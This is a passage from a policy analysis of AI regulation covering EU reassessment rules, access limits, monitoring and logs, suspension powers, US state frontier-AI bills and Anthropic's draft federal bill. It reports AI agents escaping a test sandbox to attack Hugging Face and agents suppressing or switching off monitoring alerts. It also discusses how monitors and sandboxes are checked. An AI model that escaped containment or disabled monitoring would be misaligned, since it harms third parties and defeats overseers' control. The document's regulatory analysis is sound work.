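The EU has the most developed legal test for when a change to a system matters. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which include those used for sensitive purposes such as hiring and education. Providers must put these systems through a conformity assessment, a check against the AI Act's requirements. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, they must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", even if the same customer keeps using the system.

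A substantial modification is a change that was not foreseen or planned for in the first assessment and that affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. A system that keeps learning in use does not need a new assessment for changes that the company specified and assessed at the start.

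CERRE tries the test on a retailer that buys a tool to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer starts using it to assess staff for promotion as well, feeds it attendance and performance records, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. This is probably a substantial modification. But smaller changes are harder to classify:

- The retailer uses the tool for every job it advertises.
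- It retrains the tool on the past year's applications, which may slightly shift the results for different demographic groups.
- It changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off, using settings the vendor provides.
- The vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the tool with a newer one, which significantly changes its accuracy.

The answer in each case depends heavily on what the first assessment covered. A vendor can write a broad assessment that covers many later changes, or a narrow one that leaves customers to pay for reassessment. A broad assessment could be good practice if the vendor tests the whole range, but it could also become a way to avoid retesting. A developer of a coding agent might test it once with every tool it plans to offer and the largest budget it will sell. Customers could then choose any smaller set of tools without a new test. The original test wouldn't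 cover tools that customers write later, and changes to safeguards would still need their own tests.

CERRE suggests that regulators sort changes by whether they affect the model, the tools and instructions around it, the safeguards, or the human oversight. This is a sensible start because a rule that covered only retraining would miss the last three. Regulators would still need to give examples of changes that do and do not trigger new duties, as European guidance on medical-device software already does. Under the EU's draft guidance on cybersecurity rules, the test is whether an update creates new ways to attack a product, or makes a known attack more likely or more damaging. Rules for frontier AI could use almost the same test.

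Sometimes a system's risk changes even though nobody has changed the system itself. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors. One scores patients' risk before surgery, and another uses that score to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward afterwards. The first vendor updates its product to be more accurate for elderly patients, following a plan it declared in advance. The scores now mean something slightly different, so the alarm system may perform worse, although its own vendor has changed nothing. Neither vendor has necessarily made a substantial modification. Only a test of the connected systems would find the problem, and someone at the hospital would have to know about the update.

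Small updates can also add up. Suppose each monthly update raises an agent's success rate on dangerous tasks by 2 percentage points, and the law requires a full retest after a rise of more than 5 points. If the company compares each version with the one before it, it never has to retest, even though the rate rises by 24 points in a year. If it compares each version with the last one it fully tested, it must retest after the third update. Detecting a 5-point rise would need a large test, though, because two separate 40-task tests of an unchanged system with a 50% success rate would differ by more than 10 points nearly a third of the time.

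CERRE proposes periodically checking whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification, but warns that this adds to the compliance burden. The burden seems acceptable for agents with serious hacking ability, since their developers already run tests for commercial reasons. It would be harder to justify for a small firm's hiring tool.

General-purpose assistants don't fit the European approach well because they have no initial assessment for a particular purpose to serve as a baseline. An agent might start doing high-risk work as part of a broader task without anyone deciding to use it for that. A frontier law could avoid this problem by using a tested set of abilities and permissions as the baseline instead of a purpose.

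### Limits on access

Access limits cover who may use a system and what the system can reach. Cloud providers already have many of the necessary controls. Ansari found that in May 2026 Anthropic allowed customers in its first usage tier 50 requests a minute and those in its fourth tier 4,000. That difference matters if a product runs many agents at once, so a developer that tested its product under the lower cap might reasonably have to retest it under the higher one. Account caps also need identity checks, because a cap on each account does little against someone who can open hundreds of them.

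Permission settings show only what a system is supposed to be able to do, so testers have to try to make it exceed them to find out what it can do. A common precaution is a sandbox, an isolated environment where an agent can run code without reaching anything else. Ansari found that, of the four providers, only OpenAI supplied a complete sandbox for agents, while the others mostly gave customers guidance on building their own. Inspectors would therefore have to check sandboxes in many customers' systems as well as those of a few large providers.

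### Monitoring and incident logs

Monitoring can involve automated filters, staff who review suspicious activity, and other models that read an agent's reasoning. A good way to test whether it works would be to plant realistic misuse without warning the monitoring team, then measure how much they catch and how quickly they respond. The number of alerts is a poor measure. Reading an agent's reasoning can expose an attempt to get past safeguards, but models don't always write down what led to their answer, so this shouldn't be the only check.

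After something goes wrong, logs let investigators work out what happened. An agent's logs should record which account gave the instruction, which model version acted, what tools it used and what permissions it had. Anthropic and Google already sign some of these records cryptographically so that their own systems can detect tampering. Ansari rated such signing the most robust of the twenty techniques, but outsiders cannot yet check the signatures.

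Log retention conflicts with privacy. OpenAI kept its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, but customers could arrange for it to keep none of their data. Google's cloud service required 60 days of logging for certain powerful models, including some of Anthropic's. Unless a legal duty to log incidents overrode agreements to keep no data, investigators would be unable to reconstruct some incidents. Ansari compares monitoring individual requests to surveillance of communications, and notes that privacy law is unsettled on how much such monitoring regulators can demand.

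One compromise would be to record every action an agent takes but only a small share of conversations. This would probably work for hacking agents, which do their damage through actions. It would work less well for a chatbot that explains how to make a weapon, because the harm comes from the conversation itself.

Companies also need a reason to log honestly. Ansari draws on aviation, where investigators are independent of both airlines and regulators, and recommends separating incident reports from liability. Otherwise, a company may log less to protect itself. Full immunity would go too far, since it could protect a company that ignored repeated warnings, but a law could bar penalties based on a truthful report alone. The ARI blueprint includes this protection for its disclosures on automated AI research.

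### The power to suspend

Large providers already slow down, suspend or close accounts that break their rules. A company could show that it can stop a dangerous system in an emergency by running drills that measure how long it takes to stop every agent and any copies or scheduled jobs the agents have started.

The June order against Fable 5 led Anthropic to shut out every user. A company that prepared for such an order with better identity checks and finer permissions could block one group of users or one tool without shutting down the whole system.

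The ARI blueprint would let named senior officials halt development, internal use or release, and recall a deployed system. An order would take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. This looks like a clear improvement on how the government acted in June. The government would have very little time to assemble technical evidence, but it helps that the order would stay in force while the court decides, up to a fixed limit.

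The blueprint's "material change" provisions would require a developer to report, within four business days, a major shift in how far it had automated its own AI research. Giving a deployed agent new tools would not in itself require such a report, so the blueprint leaves the retesting problem largely open.

### How much companies could do now

Fifteen of Ansari's twenty techniques rely on technology that at least one major provider already uses commercially, so regulators could impose most of the duties above without waiting for new inventions. Seven would suit a national regulator as its main tools: usage records, identified accounts, access licences, output filters, regional limits, rate limits and the ability to suspend.

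The finding is weaker than it may sound, because a technique counts as available if the basic technology is in use, even if nobody outside the company can verify it. The ratings are also one researcher's judgement. A second person rated seven of the twenty techniques, agreed on five, and differed by one step on the other two.

The techniques work best against users with few resources. Ansari rated thirteen adequate against such users, six against moderately capable ones and three against state-level ones. None was rated adequate against a state that runs the system itself, since it can leave out the filters and logs. Open models that people run on their own computers pose the same problem, because no provider can monitor or suspend their use.

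Fine-tuning creates another gap, because someone who can retrain a model can train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. But they can't remove a separate filter or prevent the provider from closing their account unless they also control the platform. This is a good reason for a law to give more weight to safeguards outside the model than to those that depend on its training.

A rule requiring one particular safeguard would also be awkward to apply because companies use different ones. Amazon sells an output filter that customers can configure, Anthropic enforces its policy on its own servers, OpenAI offers a separate checking service that customers choose to call, and Google lets customers set thresholds for several categories of harm. A better law would specify a result, such as the share of a secret set of attacks that the whole system must block.

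Inspectors' time may be a tighter constraint than technology. The ARI blueprint assigns all examinations to the government at first, because no mature market of independent assessors exists. It expects the government to keep enough expertise but probably not enough staff to examine every developer continuously, even though the scheme covers only a handful of developers. Examining every system built on their models as closely would be far more than the government could manage, so most checks would have to cover only a sample of systems.

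### The EU's postponed rules

Several of the six duties resemble those the EU AI Act already places on providers of high-risk systems. These providers must manage risks, document the system, design it for human oversight, make it accurate and robust, and monitor it after sale. The Act applies these duties based on the system's purpose or its role as a safety component in a regulated product. The Act's duties were not designed for catastrophic misuse, and a very capable hacking agent could fall outside them if nobody intended it for a listed purpose.

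Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. It gives late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the main reasons. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the change entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, with an optional template for companies.

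The amended law also clarifies a grace period that depends on what counts as a significant design change. A company that lawfully puts one unit of a system on the market before the duties begin can keep selling the same type without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore avoid rules that apply to an identical one launched in January 2028. The earlier tool's vendor would also have a reason to postpone improvements, including ones that make the tool safer, or to describe them as minor.

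Another part of the same law shows how a rule can cover the system without restricting the model's capability. It bans the sale of AI systems that produce non-consensual sexual images of real people or child sexual abuse material. For a system with a different intended purpose, the ban applies if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. According to the recitals, providers may still develop the technical capability to generate or manipulate images. Safeguards listed there include training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse, and providers should respond when users get around them.

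A similar rule could cover cyberattacks or biological weapons. The phrase "reasonable and adequate" is vague, but it allows the standard to rise as safeguards improve. The larger difficulty is that it takes an expert to judge whether an answer gives real help to a weapon-maker, whereas authorities can often recognise a prohibited image on sight.

The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification also cover connected and agentic systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. That would help with the hospital example, but someone would still have to determine which vendor's update caused the change.

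### Colorado's retreat

Colorado enacted the best-known American law of this type in 2024. It aimed to prevent algorithmic discrimination, or unfair treatment by AI systems in decisions about things like jobs and loans. It would have required companies to run risk-management programmes, write impact assessments and meet a duty of care.

None of this took effect. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by the start-up advocacy group Engine, reports that the legislature first delayed the law until 30 June 2026. A federal lawsuit then challenged its constitutionality, the Department of Justice joined the case, and a court paused enforcement. On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed SB 189, which repealed the law and replaced it with one based mainly on notice and disclosure. The new law takes effect in January 2027, and only the state's Attorney General can enforce it.

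Colorado's experience shows that broad duties on AI systems can be hard to sustain politically. Because no company ever had to comply, we can't know from Colorado whether those duties would have prevented harm or what they would have cost. New York is still considering a similar bill, S 1169, which would require independent audits of high-risk systems. The state Senate passed it and sent it to the Assembly in June.

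### How much the Texas bill proves

Critics of rules on AI use often cite Texas's HB 1709, which legislators considered until mid-March 2025. Ball and Ramakrishnan say it would have required developers, distributors and business users to write risk-management plans and impact assessments for any AI system whose decisions could have a "material impact" on a consumer's access to services or opportunities such as banking, healthcare and employment.

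The bill's broad definition of a decision included anything that could materially affect access to the service or opportunity, or its terms, so it could cover many small steps before the final choice. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a business might have had to write an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm determines who sees the advertisement. Asking a language model to help with the job description might have required one too.

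Neither example would arise if the law covered only systems that make or largely determine the final decision. The first is also overstated because it concerns a small business, and Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves say the bill exempted users that the federal government classes as small businesses. A larger employer would still have faced the problem.

Their other objections don't depend on the definition. Business users would have had to answer technical questions that even AI researchers find difficult, and some might have given up on AI or left every decision about it to senior managers. A narrower law would put fewer companies in this position, but the questions would be just as hard. Lawmakers could help by asking users only about things they control, such as permissions and staff oversight, and asking the developer about the model.

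Ball and Ramakrishnan also worry that legislators cannot foresee how people will use a general-purpose technology, and may write today's habits into law. This is a strong objection to a list of regulated uses, but a weaker one to a duty to test an agent's permissions or keep a log, because neither requires predicting how the agent will be used. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that assessments might be reasonable where a system decides on loans or health-insurance claims. The Texas bill is therefore good evidence against covering every minor decision and against asking users to explain a model they didn't build, but weak evidence against system-level duties in general.

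The EU's AI Act already uses a narrower definition. A provider can classify a system as not high-risk if it only does preparatory work for a decision on the Act's high-risk list and poses no significant risk, though the authorities can overrule the provider. A system that helps with a job description would probably not count as high-risk. But CERRE gives the example of a company whose personnel staff use a general AI assistant to summarise CVs and compare candidates, then rank the candidates by hand. It is still unclear whether this would make the company the provider of a high-risk system.

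## How do harm-based triggers work in frontier AI bills?

Colorado and Texas wrote rules around the kinds of decision a system helps to make, while frontier AI bills in the United States address disasters. Most of these bills define a disaster by a threshold, such as 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. In the frontier laws that states have enacted, coverage still depends on training compute, and the harm threshold only determines what covered companies must assess and report.

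### Four jobs for a harm figure

A harm figure can do any of these jobs in a statute:

- define the risk that a company must assess;
- start a duty to report, after an injury or a near miss;
- ground liability, so that a company pays when harm of that size occurs;
- permit the state to block a model that threatens harm of that size.

The right harm threshold depends on what it triggers. Stopping a product is drastic, so a government should probably need evidence of very serious harm before it does so. A reporting duty should start at a much lower threshold, because reporting takes little effort and regulators can learn a lot from small accidents that might have been large ones. A threshold that suits one purpose can therefore work badly when a drafter copies it into a provision with a different purpose, as Anthropic did in a federal draft bill in October 2026.

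### What the state definitions count

The final text of California's vetoed SB 1047 defined "critical harm" using the term "mass casualties," without giving a number of victims. For some kinds of disaster, it also referred to $500 million of damage. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk more exactly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

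New York's first version set the threshold for critical harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries. It also barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm. The March 2026 amendments dropped that ban and adopted California's definition. Illinois followed the same pattern, using a compute test to determine coverage and imposing safety duties on those covered.

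| Law or bill | People | Damage | How the harm must arise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text | "mass casualties" | at least $500 million, except for weapons | a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack on critical infrastructure; a serious crime by a poorly supervised model; something comparably grave |
| SB 53 | more than 50 dead or seriously injured | more than $1 billion | expert-level help with such a weapon; an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime; a model evading control |
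| RAISE Act, first version | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | at least $1 billion | such a weapon; an unsupervised act that would be a crime for a human |
| Anthropic's federal draft | more than 50 dead or seriously injured | more than $1 billion | a biological weapon; a model escaping control; a cyberattack |

The wording of a harm-based trigger matters as much as its figures. Suppose one company's AI agents break into 500 firms over a month and cause $5 million of damage at each. If the break-ins count as a single incident, the total of $2.5 billion is well above the figure in California's SB 53. If they count as 500 incidents, each is far below it. SB 53 doesn't define a single incident. How to count incidents will come up often with AI agents, because one model can run as thousands of copies at once.

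SB 53 has a separate list of "critical safety incidents", which developers must report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. It covers four events:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
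- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to produce the behaviour.

The loss-of-control clause requires a report if even one person is injured, a much lower threshold than 50 casualties. But if nobody is hurt, only the deception clause is likely to apply. SB 1047 and the original New York law were broader. Both would have required a report within 72 hours if a model acted without a user's request, its weights escaped or important controls failed, as long as the event showed an increased risk of critical harm. The amended New York law keeps the 72-hour deadline but uses California's narrower list.

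### Compute still comes first

The definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53 applies only to frontier models, so the number of deaths matters only if a developer's model exceeds the compute threshold. If a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, which is below that threshold, helped someone kill 60 people, the death toll would exceed the bill's figure, but the developer would not have to file an incident report with the state.

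The enacted laws also make little use of harm as a basis for liability. Under SB 53, a large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish, report or follow its own framework, whether or not anyone is hurt. SB 1047 would have gone further by letting the Attorney General seek larger penalties if a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety. These penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of the compute used to train the model, and 30% for a later violation. For a model trained with $100 million of compute, the maximum would have been $10 million, then $30 million.

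Among California's frontier bills, the early version of SB 1047 came closest to covering models without counting their training compute, but it still compared them with a model trained on 10^26 operations. States also have harm-based rules that don't depend on compute, but these are general laws on negligence, consumer protection and public nuisance that apply to AI companies in the same way as to other companies.

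### Anthropic's draft federal bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The company had promoted the ideas behind it since June, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay that described political institutions as slow.

Anthropic's draft bill uses both compute and harm as triggers. It treats models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). That threshold is the same as the EU's and a tenth of the states'. The harm test determines when the government may block a model. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the risk must be foreseeable and imminent, exceed California's thresholds for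 deaths or damage, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check developers' models and practices. A developer could pay its own evaluator, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of completing the assessment, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Commerce would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to stop the model. No other federal department or agency could suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

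Safety advocates attacked the draft within days. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, collects their main objections:

- The evaluators could certify themselves, with no licence or federal standard. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits.
- The judge would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluator, and would have to consider the harm a blocking order might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft has no matching instruction to consider the harm of leaving the model alone.
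- The draft would override the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Yet it would never let Commerce set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

Calvin's point about the balance is a little overstated, since a judge could not find an imminent risk of 50 deaths without considering what happens if the model stays available. But Commerce would have to show that risk first, and could still lose when the judge weighed the order's drawbacks. Bullock's worry seems more serious. The government would often depend on what the evaluator had seen inside the company, so a lenient evaluator could leave the government without a case. Hashim does say the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

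David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, thought some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but objected that the draft would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. Compute has been getting cheaper, which supports his prediction. At Foley's 2024 price estimate, 10^25 operations cost about $10 million. A revenue floor like the one in the Great American Act would protect start-ups from a low compute threshold.

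Sacks and the safety advocates could both be right, because they were criticising different parts of the bill. Its low compute threshold could require many companies to arrange evaluations. But the harm test for acting on the evaluators' findings is very hard to meet, so the government could still be unable to stop a model that worried it.

### Anthropic's reply

*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a social media response from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino promised to revise the language on overriding state law and to make it clearer that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's capacity to shut down a model. He said the bar for blocking a model could not be so high that the government never used the power when it needed to. He also welcomed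 discussion of the harm threshold, which he said came directly from California law and did not absolve companies of liability.

But California's SB 53 uses the figure to determine which risks a developer must assess, so a high figure mainly saves the developer from writing about minor ones. Under Anthropic's draft, the government has to prove in court that the harm would reach the same figure and that the danger is imminent. Commerce might well lose a case because the danger is a year away, but a developer would still have to assess that danger under SB 53.

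The imminence test works especially badly for open models. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them, so the government can act only before release. But the attack it wants to prevent might come many months later, after somebody removes the safeguards and learns to use the model. A judge could reasonably decide that such a harm was likely but not imminent.

Cimino compared the proposed court process to existing powers over urgent workplace and chemical dangers. Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, answered that the workplace law lets the government get a temporary order without first notifying the company, which stops the product or process while the dispute continues. He wanted the same for AI models because some mistakes with them might be irreversible. ARI's proposed 72-hour emergency orders would come close to this while limiting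 abuse.

Anthropic's caution is understandable after the June export order against Fable 5. If Anthropic's account is right, the government could not have met the draft's harm test, since weaker models could do the same thing. It is less clear whether the draft would have prevented the order. TechSpot reports that other agencies could not suspend a model under the draft, while Cimino said the new power would not replace export controls. Both can be true if requiring an export licence doesn't count as a suspension, but then the draft would not have protected Anthropic from the order.

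### Amodei's November plan

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed an outline for legislation that depends much less on proving harm. It has five elements: required risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits on AI systems that improve their successors, and a slower pace at the frontier generally. The government could block risky training. If a new model were much stronger than the last one, its developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next. Amodei still opposed a general pause, which he called infeasible and undesirable.

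A jump in capability would trigger this kind of waiting period, without anyone having to show that 50 people were about to die. Congress would therefore have to decide what "much stronger" means and who measures it. SB 1047 raised the same problem by comparing new models with a 2024 reference. But a mistake would do less harm here, because a developer wrongly covered by the rule would lose one use of its model for two or three months and could still sell it.

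Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter version. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and Amodei said the delay could grow (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*, 2026). The company also delayed the start of pre-training for its next model by at least six weeks. These steps show that one company can tolerate a short wait, but they provide little evidence of how well a legally required one would work, since Anthropic decides for itself which models count. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the new Democratic majorities to be more receptive to legislation than the White House.

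### The attack on Hugging Face under each definition

The July attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, is the best real case for comparing these definitions. OpenAI was evaluating the hacking ability of experimental models when agents running on them escaped their isolated test environment. California alleges in its complaint that about 700 agents attacked over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the agents seemed to be looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. The agents accessed five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no effect on other customer-facing models, datasets or applications.

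Suppose that the experimental models met every coverage test and that every law had been in force.

| Definition | Would the attack meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, critical harm | no | no casualties, and no known damage near $500 million |
| SB 1047, safety incident | very probably | the models acted without a user's request and controls failed |
| SB 53, materialised catastrophic risk | no | the right kind of conduct, but far too little damage |
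| SB 53, loss of control | no | no reported death or injury |
| SB 53, deception of the developer | arguable | depends on how the agents got past OpenAI's controls |
| RAISE Act, first version, safety incident | very probably | wording close to SB 1047's |
| RAISE Act, as amended | same as SB 53 | the definitions are California's |
| Anthropic's draft, power to block | probably not | a cyberattack and an escape, but no clear sign of imminent harm on the required scale |

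Hundreds of agents escaped OpenAI's control and attacked another company for days, but it is uncertain whether the main state law required anyone to report it. That depends on the law's deception clause. OpenAI could argue that its agents broke through a barrier without deceiving anyone, or that the evaluation invited hacking. California could reply that an evaluation of hacking skill isn't designed to make a model deceive OpenAI, and that agents able to do this much damage to OpenAI's controls clearly raise the risk of a catastrophe.

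A later finding fits the clause better. OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). If the agents hid this from the company, their behavior looks close to what the drafters had in mind.

Mowshowitz thinks the thresholds are too high. Opponents of lower ones used to raise nightmare scenarios about what might count, he writes, but legislators now have a real example in the attack on Hugging Face. This is a good argument for a lower reporting threshold but a weaker one for a lower threshold for blocking a model, because Hugging Face's losses were modest and a government that could halt models over losses of that size would have a great deal of discretion.

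### California's lawsuit

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued two OpenAI entities on 16 November. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public-nuisance law, which concerns interference with rights a community shares. Neither law sets a compute threshold or a minimum number of casualties. That page does not mention SB 53, although the ban on "unlawful" practices can let a prosecutor rely on a breach of another statute.

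Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, removed their safeguards for testing and used an environment with known kinds of weakness. He alleges that the company missed or ignored earlier signs of escape and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The complaint also describes similar attacks discovered later, including some on foreign government databases that hold health information. According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27.

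OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. It said it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since July. Those steps may count in its favour when a court decides what it still has to change, but the fact that other companies have the same problem suggests, if anything, that the problem was foreseeable.

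The state wants court orders to end the alleged practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the two defendants would owe $400,000 in total. A court might count violations differently, such as by the number of people who saw a misleading statement, and reach a far larger sum. For a company of OpenAI's size, an order about how it runs its tests would probably matter more than the money.

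California courts have accepted public-nuisance claims over dangerous products, including against companies that promoted lead paint for use in homes. Proving one here may be difficult because the state has to show a threat to the wider public, and the known intrusion hit a small number of organisations. Still, Bonta could file within four months of the attack without first establishing how the experimental models were trained. Under the leaked version of Anthropic's draft, a state court might have been unable to order OpenAI to suspend a model over such a risk, although Anthropic says the draft preserves ordinary state liability.

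### Predicting and proving harm

None of these definitions gives a probability. A developer might think its model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of contributing to a $10 billion disaster next year. Many people would call that risk material, although the expected loss of $10 million sounds manageable. SB 53 initially leaves the developer to judge whether a risk is material, and two honest companies could disagree.

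Developers can't adequately measure the risk of a catastrophe by testing for it directly. If a developer runs 3,000 realistic trials and none ends in disaster, it can be 95% confident only that the chance of disaster per trial is below about 1 in 1,000. That limit is too high for a system that people use millions of times a day, and nobody can ethically run a trial of a pandemic. Developers therefore estimate catastrophic risk by testing whether a model has the skills that a catastrophe would require. A harm-based rule that applies before the harm occurs thus relies on capability evaluations and is subject to their uncertainty about budgets, scaffolds and cheating.

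After a disaster, the uncertainty is about whether the model caused it. Suppose a group using ordinary tools has a 2% chance of building a working weapon, and a model raises that to 5%. About three in five of the groups that succeed with the model's help would have failed without it, so a court could find that the model probably made the difference. If the chance without the model were 4%, the proportion would be only one in five. SB 53's phrase "materially contribute" seems to require less than proof that the model probably made the difference, but how much less is unclear. The law also excludes harm from information that was already publicly available in a similar form, so lawyers would have to argue about what the group could have found in public sources.

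New York's first version was more careful about harm inflicted by another person. It counted a developer's activities as a cause only if they were a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable result, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented or reduced it. These conditions give a court definite criteria to apply. They also make it harder to hold a developer responsible for misuse of a general-purpose model, because such a model has so many possible users and uses.

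The Hugging Face case was simpler because OpenAI's own agents carried out the attack and no outside criminal was involved. There were also records of what the agents did. Harm-based liability may work much better for loss of control than for misuse, at least while investigators can still trace which model acted.

Waiting for harm before applying a rule is dangerous when the harm could be thousands of deaths. The prospect of liability can make companies careful in advance, but only up to the amount they can pay. A firm with $200 million in assets loses the same amount whether it causes $200 million of damage or $20 billion, so liability is the weakest deterrent for the disasters that frontier laws are meant to prevent. This is a strong reason to keep duties that apply before harm occurs.

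Harm definitions still have an advantage over measures of compute and general capability because they describe what the public fears. The definition of a mass-casualty attack doesn't go out of date when developers find a cheaper way to train, and it applies equally well to a distilled model, a small specialised one or a hundred agents working together. Harm definitions also help a company focus its testing on relevant skills, since a model's ability in poetry or tax law has no bearing on whether it could release a pathogen.

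A law loses most of that advantage if it covers only frontier models, and much of the rest if it applies only after somebody is hurt. Legislators could recover a good deal of it by separating the rules on incidents from the rules on which models are covered. A duty to report any loss of control over an AI agent that reaches someone else's computers, regardless of training compute or injury, would have covered the attack on Hugging Face without a debate about deception.

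## Who would carry the duties, and who is able to?

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI alone had trained the models, built the system and deployed it, so there was little doubt about who should answer for the attack. Most AI products have several companies behind them, so one company may know about a danger that only another can fix, and that other company may never hear about it.

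### What each party knows, controls and can afford

Many products depend on a cloud host as well as the developer, integrator and deployer. The host owns the data centres where the model runs. The table compares these four parties for a typical product built on another company's model.

| Party | What it knows about the risk | What it can change | Can it afford compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| developer | training methods, test results, failures at other customers; little about each product | the model, its safety training, who gets access | yes, if it is one of the largest |
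| integrator | the product's tools, instructions and permissions; little about the model's training | everything around the model, and the choice of model | often not, if it is small |
| deployer | the real tasks, the people affected, the mistakes staff notice | settings, staff oversight, whether to use the product at all | varies, and few have AI specialists |
| cloud host | account names and volume of use, but usually not the purpose | whether an account keeps running, and how fast | yes |

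*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that users know best what they will do with a system, but may not know about weaknesses that arise earlier in the supply chain. Developers know more about those weaknesses but less about how the system will be used. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine. With improved models and oversight tools, it did much better on a second attempt in Anthropic's own offices. When it moved to the offices of the Wall Street Journal, it lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and bought live fish. A developer that tests only on its own premises may learn little about how an agent copes with strangers who try to trick it.

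Integrators can greatly change a model's risk at low cost. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research on techniques for improving a finished model, such as fine-tuning and scaffolding. Most of these techniques raised benchmark scores more than using five times the training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. An integrator can also make a model less safe without noticing, because fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakens its safety training.

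### The cheapest way to avoid harm

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) would place liability on whichever of these parties can reduce the expected harm at the least cost, a principle it takes from a 1987 work by Shavell on the economics of accident law. The same reasoning applies to a duty to test or monitor.

For some hazards, it is clear who should carry the duty. Gardhouse and colleagues note that a developer can stop a model from reproducing sensitive training data more reliably than thousands of integrators with overlapping safeguards could. An integrator is better placed than the developer to decide whether an agent may email strangers.

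The principle doesn't single out one party when several can each remove part of the same risk. Suppose an agent's mistakes cost a customer $400,000 a year on average. The integrator can halve that for $60,000 by tightening permissions. The developer can halve what remains by training the model to ignore malicious instructions, which costs $2 million but protects 1,000 similar products. Both measures are worth taking. The developer's saves $100,000 per product, or $100 million in all. But if the law puts the whole loss on integrators, the developer has no legal reason to act, and no single integrator would pay $2 million to save $100,000.

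Existing liability law doesn't settle the matter either. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) sets out two arguments for making the company behind an AI system pay for the system's mistakes. If the system is like an employee, its employer is liable for the employee's entire share of the fault. If it is like a product, the manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost among the public. When several companies are involved, the two arguments can support holding different companies liable, because the deployer is more like an employer and the developer or integrator is more like a manufacturer.

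### A hospital's agent

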